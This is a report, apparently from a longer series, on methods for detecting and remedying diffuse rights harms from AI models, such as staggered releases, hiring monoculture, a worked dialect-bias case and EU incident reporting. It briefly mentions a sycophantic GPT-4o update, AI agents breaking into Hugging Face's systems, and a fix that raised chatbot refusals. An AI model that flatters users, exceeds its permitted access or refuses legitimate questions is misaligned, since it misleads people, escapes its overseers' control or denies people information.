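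Even a randomised experiment can mislead if one group's treatment affects the other. If a developer gives half of all job applicants a better tool for writing CVs, those applicants may take interviews from the other half. If the interview rate rose by one percentage point in the first group and fell by one in the second, the tool would appear to have a benefit of two points, although no additional person got an interview.

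### Staggered releases

Companies often release a feature in one country before another, which gives researchers a comparison group without an experiment. In 2023 the petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada full access to an AI writing tool 11 weeks before users in Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used the delay to estimate the tool's effect from 1.5 million petitions. Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from another:

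effect = change in countries with the tool − change in Australia.

Access to the tool lengthened the median petition by about 54 words (49%) and raised the similarity between petitions by 0.056 (23%) on a scale from −1 to 1. The share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3. The tool may therefore have had no effect on this share, or it may have prevented 6 in 100 petitions from receiving a comment in that time.

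The method assumes that petitions in all four countries would have changed in parallel without the tool. Corpus and colleagues checked that petitions changed in parallel before the release, but an event in one country during the 11 weeks could still have disrupted this pattern. For example, Australia held a national referendum in October 2023, which could have changed what Australians petitioned about. The results were consistent when the researchers added New Zealand and India to the comparison, so a purely Australian event is an unlikely explanation. They also found similar changes among people who wrote petitions both before and after the tool arrived.

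A developer could make small harms easier to detect by introducing a new model in randomly chosen regions a few months apart. Researchers could then compare benefit refusals or interview rates across regions. The approach fails if people in the waiting regions can easily get the model elsewhere, or if the developer starts with the regions where it expects the fewest problems.

### Bans and outages

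Researchers can also learn about a model's effects when people suddenly lose access to it. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for four weeks in spring 2023 after the country's data protection authority intervened. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) used public activity on the coding platform GitHub to compare software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, with 88,022 developers across the three countries. Productivity in Italy fell by 6.4% during the ban. Because everyone in Italy lost access at once, the result could not depend on which people had chosen to adopt ChatGPT.

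The length of the study made a large difference. An earlier analysis of the same ban compared the four days before it with the first four days after it began and found no significant overall effect. Bonabi and colleagues covered 16 weeks, arguing that software projects move too slowly for a few days to be informative. Some Italians could also have evaded the ban with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. If a quarter of the affected users had done so, the true effect of losing access would have been about 8.5% instead of the estimated 6.4%. The researchers tested for evasion and concluded that it was unlikely to have changed their results much.

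An outage at a model's supplier could provide similar evidence about hiring if employers screened applicants by hand until the service returned. But many employers would probably wait, and a one-day outage would affect too few applicants to reveal a difference of one percentage point. Bans and outages are also poorly suited to detecting harms that build up slowly or persist after people stop using a model.

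### Following the same people

Some effects take months to become large. The trade news site PPC Land describes a study of pupils who used AI for homework. The harm to their exam results was small in the first month but reached 22% in mathematics after six months, so a four-week study would have missed most of it. Rao and colleagues cite an argument that long-term tracking may be necessary to identify "delayed and diffuse impacts", but workshop participants told them that this is difficult.

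People may also lose privacy gradually. In *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment with personalised chatbots, participants felt closer to the chatbot and disclosed more about themselves with each session. This happened in every experimental group, so differences between the groups cannot explain it. The researchers do not conclude that closeness caused the disclosures. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) summarises an older experiment in which 118 participants instead disclosed less over three weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Mitsuku. Results from one generation of chatbots may not apply to the next.

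The main practical difficulty is keeping people in the study. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users spent less time with other people. But of the 1,182 people who completed the first survey, only 439 (37%) completed the second about a year later. The researchers applied a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each person was to return and adjusts the results to match. The correction depends on assumptions about the people who left, and nobody can fully check these.

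Without such assumptions, the data give only a wide range for how common a harm is. If 44 of the 439 returning users had reported a particular harm, the share of all 1,182 who had suffered it could be anywhere from 4%, if none of the missing people had, to 67%, if all of them had.

Panel studies alone also cannot show whether AI companionship lowers well-being or unhappy people seek more of it. Researchers can reduce this problem by starting with an experiment. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed up with people who, a year earlier, had taken part in a five-week experiment that assigned social and emotional use of AI. However, the follow-up looked for characteristics and motives that predicted problematic use, and these were not randomly assigned.

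### Experiments on people's rights

Companies already experiment on their users. Change.org tested its writing tool on some users for 26 weeks before releasing it to everyone, and changed the tool's instructions during the test. Such tests become harder to justify when they may lead to a lost job or a privacy leak.

If a new version raises the rate of a harm from 1.0% to 1.1%, an experiment with 163,000 people in each group would harm about 163 additional people. Releasing the version to 100 million users without an experiment would harm 100,000 more people, and the developer might never find out. This is a strong reason to test, but it leaves open what the developer owes the 163, who did not agree to take a risk for everyone else. Under the UN Guiding Principles, the benefit to others does not offset the harm to them.

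An experiment is easiest to defend when nobody knows which version is better. If a developer already has good evidence that a model discriminates, it should not assign more people to that model to measure the damage precisely. If it cannot introduce the correction everywhere at once, it can start in randomly chosen places. It can also run both versions on the same past job applications without using either result in a decision. This shows how the models' ratings differ, but not what recruiters would have done with them.

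Consent is another difficulty. Participants in *Living with AI Companions* gave informed consent before each survey, and an ethics board approved the study. A job applicant whose CV a recruiter gives to a model has no opportunity to consent. The deployer would have to inform affected third parties of the experiment, let them choose a human decision, and correct any decision that the experiment made worse. An independent board should also be able to stop the experiment early. But one participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe said an organisation can take months to approve even studies that are exempt from the full rules on human subjects.

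### When many employers use the same model

A deployer can't detect some harms from its own records, even if they are complete. An employer can see that it rejected an applicant, but it can't see that nine other employers rejected the same person because they use the same software.

Bommasani and colleagues obtained rare evidence on this from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games. Their data cover 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. The company's algorithms recommended against 41.8% of applications on average, and employers typically rejected those applicants. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none, compared with about 3% (0.418⁴) if each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants. Among people who applied to ten, 4% were recommended for none, compared with about 1 in 6,000 under the same assumption.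 The researchers also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce when they used each position's actual rejection rate.

Unsuitable applicants would fail repeatedly under any system, so the researchers checked whether the pattern was unusual by examining an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Repeated rejections in that experiment were as common as they would be if each company decided independently. This comparison probably overstates the effect of sharing one supplier, because the experiment's designers made the invented applicants about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability.

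In a simulation, the researchers used 495 of the company's models to assess 939 applicants, and every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, applicants would have had to apply to 25 positions similar to those they had chosen, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

The same data show how combining results across positions can hide discrimination. Under a US guideline, regulators may investigate when one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 90%, so a supplier that reported only this ratio would appear to comply. But about 11% of the positions with enough data failed this test for Black applicants, and these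 positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications.

These algorithms judged game results and were not language models. The evidence for language models comes from simulations. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), many more applicants got no interviews when all firms used the same model. The increase was much smaller when firms used different models from one company, or all used the latest models. Sharing a single model has a large effect because the firms tend to reject the same applicants. If ten firms each interview a quarter of the applicants and choose independently, about 6% of applicants get no interview (0.75¹⁰). If all ten use the same ranking for the same kind of job, 75% get none.

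Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that this does not make society worse off. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm, because a firm whose first choice has taken another job will hire the next person on the list. They add that a shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and correct, since there is only one ranking to examine. They take more seriously the objection that firms lose information when they all rely on one judgement, though combining many algorithms could reduce that loss.

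Hedden and Raghavan's argument is convincing about the total number of unemployed people, so researchers should not count everyone a shared model rejects as an additional unemployed person. It is less reassuring about rights, because a model that marks people down for their dialect disadvantages the same people at every firm. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm with an extreme bias would exclude a whole group. A shared model makes discrimination easier to detect only if somebody can see the results. pymetrics gave each applicant one identification number across all employers. The developer of a general-purpose model has no such number for people whose CVs recruiters paste into a chatbot, so employers would have to link their records with one another's.

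### Whether shared tools narrow public expression

A writing tool may help each user and still make public debate less varied. Independent raters judged the Change.org petitions written with access to AI to be better written and more persuasive on average, but the petitions were also more alike, which no single writer could notice.

The most reliable evidence of narrowing comes from an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which some short-story writers received an idea from AI. Their stories were more alike than those of writers who worked without help. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) reanalysed the 293 stories with three language models and found the effect each time.

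Evidence from real websites is much weaker, because the usual measure of similarity also depends on the length of the texts. Researchers convert each text into an embedding and calculate how closely the embeddings point in the same direction. Using this method, Liu had reported that conservative Reddit users began to write more alike after ChatGPT's release. When he and Shu cut the same comments to different lengths, the 150-word versions were more similar to one another than the 10-word versions were. This difference was eight times as large as the change Liu had reported.

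They then replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, which removed any real change in what people wrote. The random comments still reproduced 81% of the difference Liu had found between conservatives and progressives. Liu withdrew the finding in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026) after repeating the analysis on all 6 million comments. An apparent narrowing on technical question-and-answer sites also disappeared once he and Shu accounted for length.

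This casts some doubt on the petition result. Petitions became 49% longer when the tool arrived, and Liu and Shu list the study among those whose design makes them vulnerable to this problem, though they do not claim that its result is wrong. Corpus and colleagues could check whether the effect holds by comparing only petitions of similar length. Even if it does, similar wording does not prove that people are petitioning for fewer causes, a change that would matter more for freedom of expression. So far there is good evidence that AI can narrow what a group of people writes, but not that it has narrowed public debate.

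### The dispute over undetected harm

People who favour "evidence-based AI policy" want governments to meet a high standard of evidence before they regulate. For diffuse harms, this means effects nobody can measure should not drive policy. Critics can imagine any number of invisible harms, and precautions can also do harm, for example by making a chatbot refuse lawful questions. Liu's retraction supports this view, because a government that had acted on his first result would have tried to correct a change that came from the length of comments. Li and colleagues, who want more attention to gradual harms, also accept that a change in users is not in itself a harm and that researchers must specify which adverse outcome they are looking for.

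Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. They note that similar demands for evidence helped to delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. Harms to rights may well be among the neglected risks. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that discrimination and human rights harms are hard to express as clear estimates, and that the problem of connecting usage data with real-world effects is still unsolved. Li and colleagues write that the difficulties of detection "are not evidence that the risk is absent".

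The more statistical power a study has, the more reassuring it is when the study finds no harm. Suppose a regulator thinks it equally likely that a model has no effect and that it raises the rate of a harm from 1.0% to 1.1%. A study with 2,000 people in each group would find no significant difference 94% of the time if the model caused this harm, and 95% of the time if it had no effect. Finding no difference therefore lowers the probability of harm only from 50% to 49.7%. With 163,000 people in each group, the same finding would lower it to about 17%. The statement "we found no evidence of harm" would be accurate in both cases, but only the larger study gives much reason to believe that the model is safe.

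Low statistical power is not evidence of harm either, and the comparison with tobacco has limits. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer many times over, so even fairly small studies could find the link. A 10% increase in a harm is far harder to establish, and an honest investigation may remain inconclusive for years. Casper and colleagues propose that regulation should first aim to help people identify and study risks. Someone who doubts that diffuse harms are serious could support requiring developers to stagger releases or give researchers data, without agreeing to restrict what models may do. Such rules would still cost developers money and could expose users' data, so they also need some justification.

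## Deciding what the evidence shows, reporting it and correcting the model

A cluster of complaints or a gap in test results may reflect a rights impact, a flaw in the data or chance. Before treating it as a finding, a developer has to estimate the size of the effect, test other explanations and state how uncertain the estimate is. It then has to decide whom to tell, what to fix and what it owes the people already harmed.

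### Setting the rule before seeing the result

Ziosi and colleagues explain that in standard risk management, an organisation decides what counts as a significant or acceptable risk before it analyses the risk. Otherwise, a developer that has already seen a gap of three percentage points could decide that only a gap of five counts. To prevent this, the developer can write down in advance the indicator, the groups it will compare, the smallest gap that matters and its response to each possible result. If an outside body holds a dated copy, the developer cannot quietly change the plan.

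For any null result, the plan should require the developer to state the smallest difference that the study would probably have detected.

Agreement between two sources is most convincing when they could not have made the same mistake. In terms of odds,

odds after the evidence = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂,

where each *L* is how many times more likely a source's result is if the harm is real than if it is not. Suppose a developer initially puts the probability of a harm at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. An unusual number of reports, three times as likely if the harm is real, raises the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. A second source of equal strength with unrelated errors raises them to 9 to 4, or 69%. But if the second source is a set of forum posts by the people who filed the reports, the probability stays close to 43%.

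When sources disagree, averaging their results is rarely useful. The developer needs to find out which sources could have missed the harm.

### Weighing a false alarm against a missed harm

Let *p* be the probability that the harm is real, *F* the cost of acting on a false alarm and *M* the cost of missing a real harm. Acting has the lower expected cost when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

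*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The threshold depends on the action. A notice that tells users to check a legal deadline does little harm if it proves unnecessary. If missing a real harm would be 49 times as bad as adding an unnecessary notice, the developer should add the notice once *p* exceeds 2%. Retraining the model can introduce new errors. If retraining unnecessarily would be as bad as missing a real harm, the threshold for retraining is 50%. When *p* is 43%, the developer should add the notice and keep investigating before retraining the model.

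Nobody can measure the burdens of false alarms and missed harms exactly. False alarms mostly burden the developer, while users and third parties suffer the missed harms, so the developer should not be the only one to set the ratio between these burdens.

### An invented case: housing advice in a minority dialect

Suppose tenants in some country have 14 days to contest an eviction notice. A chatbot answers 600,000 questions about eviction a year, 60,000 of them in a minority dialect. Over three months the developer receives 300 reports of wrong housing advice, 75 of them from people who write in the dialect. The dialect therefore accounts for a tenth of the questions but a quarter of the reports, which is enough to trigger the betting test described earlier. However, a tenants' association has been urging dialect speakers to complain.

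The developer adds a notice to every answer about eviction and writes a plan. It defines a serious error as giving a wrong deadline or denying a right the tenant has. It chooses two percentage points as the smallest gap that matters, because a gap that size would mean 1,200 extra serious errors a year. It will treat a gap as real if the 95% confidence interval excludes zero, and will rule out a gap that matters only if the whole interval is below two points.

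Dialect speakers then write 1,000 questions in both the dialect and the standard language. Housing lawyers grade the answers without knowing which version of the question produced them.

| Serious error in the answer to | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The dialect version only | 70 |
| The standard version only | 30 |
| Both versions | 50 |
| Neither version | 850 |

The error rate is 12% in the dialect and 8% in the standard language. The gap is four percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2.1 to 5.9.

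The developer's usage data seem to contradict this. Its classifier flags errors in 6.9% of dialect conversations and 7.4% of standard ones, so dialect speakers appear slightly better off. To check, reviewers read 400 random conversations of each kind, with the users' permission. They find 48 errors in the dialect conversations, 24 of which the classifier had flagged, and 32 in the standard ones, 26 of which it had flagged. The classifier missed half of the errors in the dialect conversations and less than a fifth of those in the standard ones, which hid the gap.

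| Source | Result | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reports | Dialect speakers sent 25% of reports | The first sign of a problem nobody had tested for | Whether they suffer more errors or complain more readily |
| Paired test | Gap of 4 points (2.1 to 5.9) | The same question gets a worse answer in the dialect | Whether real questions resemble the test |
| Classifier | 6.9% flagged in the dialect, 7.4% in the standard language | Coverage of all conversations | Errors that it misses |
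| Reviewed conversations | 12% and 8% wrong; gap of −0.1 to 8.1 points | Errors in real use, and the reason for the conflict | Users who refused permission |
| Outside researchers | Gap of 3.4 points (1.6 to 5.2) in 1,000 new pairs | A check that does not rely on the developer | What happened to tenants |
| Incident databases and tribunal records | No database entry; three tenants blamed a chatbot for a missed deadline | Evidence that a wrong answer may cost someone an appeal | How often this happens, and in which dialect |
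| Survey of 1,200 tenants facing eviction | 10% missed the deadline in both groups | A limit on the size of any difference | Differences below about 5 points |

The survey does not refute the other results. Suppose 30% of tenants facing eviction ask the chatbot, and half of those who get a serious error miss the deadline because of it. If the rate of serious errors is four percentage points higher for dialect speakers, the share of them who miss the deadline would rise by only 0.6 points (30% × 4% × 50%). With 600 people in each group, the survey had little chance of detecting a difference that small.

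### Testing rival explanations

The paired test used the same questions in dialect and in the standard language, so its results can't be due to dialect speakers asking harder questions. To check whether the chatbot is reacting to informal spelling rather than the dialect, the developer sends standard-language versions with equally informal spelling. The error rate stays at 8%.

Housing law might also differ between regions, and the chatbot might guess the tenant's region from the dialect. When the developer states the region in every question, the gap falls from four points to three. Wrong guesses may explain about a quarter of the gap, though a fall that small could also be due to chance.

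The tenants' association accounts for part of the excess in reports. The error rate is 12% for dialect speakers and 8.4% for all users, so dialect speakers have 1.43 times the average risk of an error. Their share of reports is 2.5 times their share of questions, so they report each error 2.5 / 1.43, or 1.75, times as readily as the average user.

The developer can now conclude that the chatbot makes serious errors more often when people ask about eviction in the dialect. If real questions resemble the test, the chatbot makes about 2,400 extra errors a year, with a range of 1,200 to 3,600. The developer cannot conclude that the cause is prejudice, that anyone broke the law or that a particular number of tenants lost their homes.

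### Correcting the model and measuring again

Closing the gap would not solve the whole problem, because most serious errors occur in the standard language. At an error rate of 8%, the model makes 43,200 serious errors a year on the 540,000 questions in the standard language, compared with 7,200 in the dialect. A developer that tracked only the gap could also narrow it by giving everyone worse answers, so it has to track both error rates.

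OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update because the previous version was better. In this case the older version has the same fault, so the developer trains the chatbot to be more cautious. Serious errors in the dialect fall from 12% to 5%, but refusals rise from 1% to 9%. The share of dialect speakers who get no usable answer therefore rises from 13% to 14%, and the correction has replaced some wrong information with refusals, which restrict access to information.

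The developer then makes the chatbot look up the current law before it answers. The chatbot also asks which region the tenant lives in, but it doesn't ask for an address because that would collect more personal data than it needs. The developer tests this version on 1,000 new pairs of questions that were not used in training. The chatbot now makes serious errors on 4.4% of questions in the dialect and 4.0% in the standard language, and it refuses 1% in both. In 22 pairs only the dialect answer has a serious error, and in 18 only the standard-language answer does, so the interval for the gap runs from −0.8 to 1.6 percentage points.

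That meets the rule in the plan. A gap of 1.6 points would still mean almost 1,000 extra errors a year, so the developer should publish the interval and repeat the test after each update. It should also test other dialects, because the same fault may affect speakers whom no association has encouraged to complain.

### Serious-incident reports under the Code of Practice

If the chatbot's model has systemic risk and its developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice, the developer may also have to report the fault. Under the commitments that Samwald and colleagues drafted, serious incidents include infringements of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights. For such an infringement, a signatory must send the AI Office an initial report within 15 days of learning of its model's involvement. It must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final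 report within 60 days after that. The initial report is due within ten days for a death, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

If the developer in the housing case became aware of the incident on 1 April, its initial report would be due by 16 April, with updates by 14 May and 11 June. If it resolved the incident on 1 July, the final report would be due by 30 August. Under the Code, resolving an incident includes taking measures to rectify the harm where possible, so correcting the model alone would not resolve it.

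It is much less clear whether the developer ever becomes "aware" in the required sense. An infringement is a legal conclusion, so lawyers would have to decide whether the dialect indicates ethnic origin, whether equality law covers a chatbot's advice and whether the developer can justify the difference. The Code requires a report even if the developer only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused an infringement, but it does not specify how sure the developer must be that an infringement occurred. A cautious developer would therefore report after the paired test, while another might wait for a court ruling, which may never come.

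The contents required in these reports suit a single event better than a statistical pattern. The initial report must give the start and end dates, the harm, the victim or affected group, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the developer's response. The final report adds a root cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring. The Commission published a form based on these requirements in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

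A developer can still report a diffuse harm, because under the Code it can give approximate dates and identify an affected group instead of individual victims. In the housing case, the start date could be the date the faulty version was released. The 2,000 lost interviews in the earlier hiring example are harder to report because nobody can trace the chain of events for any one applicant.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents by their effects. Such a definition would let a developer report the housing errors without first deciding whether they were unlawful.

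### The Commission's draft guidance

The European Commission has explained how it reads the phrase about fundamental rights only in its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). That guidance covers high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software, and expressly excludes general-purpose models. The draft appears to be the latest version as of early December 2026, although the AI Act set an August 2025 deadline for the guidance.

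Under the draft, companies should report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". One example is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. A slight disadvantage for 200,000 applicants is large in scale, but a company could argue that it does not significantly interfere with any one person's rights.

The draft's test of causation raises a similar difficulty. Under this test, an incident causes a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. In the hiring example, 91 of every 100 affected applicants are rejected, and 90 would have been rejected anyway. The chance that the model caused a particular applicant's rejection is therefore 1 in 91. No individual applicant could meet the test, although the model clearly caused lost interviews across the group.

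The draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), asks when the incident happened, when it was detected and when the manufacturer knew it was reportable. With a diffuse harm, these dates may be years apart.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, an EU law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, delayed most of the duties for high-risk systems. The rules for stand-alone systems now start in December 2027. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. An employer could therefore keep using an unmodified CV screening tool from 2026 without these rules applying to it. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not they are modified.

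Guidance on monitoring will also come late. The Commission was due to adopt a binding template for high-risk systems' monitoring plans by February 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that guidance with a template, due by 2 September 2027, has replaced that requirement.

From December 2027, some deployers of high-risk systems must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and update the assessment if relevant circumstances change. Uuk reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to send the results to a national authority, which could give regulators some of the information developers lack.

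The Omnibus makes measurement easier because, according to Orrick, it extends the legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could rely on it. The law does not require this testing, but developers who use sensitive data for it must show that doing so is strictly necessary, consider synthetic or less sensitive data first, and delete the data in good time.

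The Omnibus also determines who receives some of the reports. A developer that builds a high-risk product on its own general-purpose model will report serious incidents to the AI Office, while a recruitment company that builds on another firm's model will report to a national authority. National authorities must tell the Commission about incidents, so its officials could in principle notice the same fault in several products.

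### Audits and reporting in the United States

In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

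None of these headline commitments concerns rights. An auditor could check that a company has controls against cyberattacks without asking whether its chatbot gives worse advice in some dialects. The January standards and the auditors' instructions will determine whether any audit covers discrimination or privacy. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the framework binding, but that would not broaden what it covers.

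The accord also raises the question of who checks the auditors, which Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO*. Desai's company sells AI audits and might gain from stricter accreditation, but the question is fair, because an auditor has a reason not to upset a company it depends on for work.

US law does not always require even serious AI security incidents to be reported. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Arnold and Llerena (2026) called for stronger duties to share information in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. OpenAI disclosed that incident to the EU's AI Office, but Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the EU's reporting duty may not cover future incidents either. People in the United States whose rights an AI system has affected can still rely on ordinary law, as the scholars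 did in the humanities grants case, but they first have to learn what happened.

### Incentives not to look

A developer that monitors its own model chooses the question, the threshold and often the grader. In *GPAI Code of Practice*, ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in the consultations on the Code, objects that the Code also lets developers decide which systemic risks are acceptable. It adds that developers can avoid independent evaluation by declaring a model similarly safe to another, or if they find no suitable evaluator.

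Reporting duties can make this conflict of interest worse, because a developer that never tests dialects may never learn of anything to report. Testing also creates evidence that tenants could use in court. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but people can still sue over the facts in it.

The Commission can fine developers for concealing a known incident, which gives them a reason to report it but little reason to look for unknown ones. A duty to run certain tests and publish the results, including null results, would address this more directly, because developers would no longer benefit from not knowing about incidents.

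Someone also has to check the results. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify those declarations. To check effects on rights, regulators could start cheaply by keeping their own secret set of paired questions and sending them to chatbots from ordinary accounts.

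### Remedies for people already harmed

Correcting a model does not help a tenant who has already missed the deadline. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company that caused or contributed to a harm should help remedy it. Remedies can include apologising, paying compensation, restoring what the person lost and taking steps to prevent the harm from happening again.

In the housing case, speed matters most because many of the people affected may still be in time to appeal. About 23,000 people will have asked about eviction in the past 14 days (assuming one question each), and roughly 1,900 of them will have received a serious error. The developer should message everyone who asked, because its classifier misses too many errors to identify everyone who received one. The message should not mention eviction on a locked screen, where a relative or flatmate might see it.

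If tenants have missed the deadline to appeal, the developer can confirm in writing what the chatbot told them, which may help them ask a tribunal to accept a late appeal. It can also pay for legal advice and compensate people who lost money or a home. The tenants' association could help find people who have deleted their accounts. If the developer has deleted the conversations, it should accept other evidence, such as a screenshot.

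Compensation works badly when nobody can identify the victims. In the hiring example, 182,000 applicants were rejected, and 2,000 of them lost an interview because of the model. If a lost interview were worth €500, the total would be €1 million. Dividing that equally among all the rejected applicants would give each about €5.50. Most of the money would go to people who lost nothing, and the 2,000 would get about 1% of what they lost.

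Employers could do better by assessing the old applications again, with a corrected model or by hand, and offering anyone whose result changes an interview for the next suitable vacancy. This would find some of the right people, but only if the employers had kept the applications and the developer could tell them which model version they had used. The contract would have to provide for both before the model was in use.
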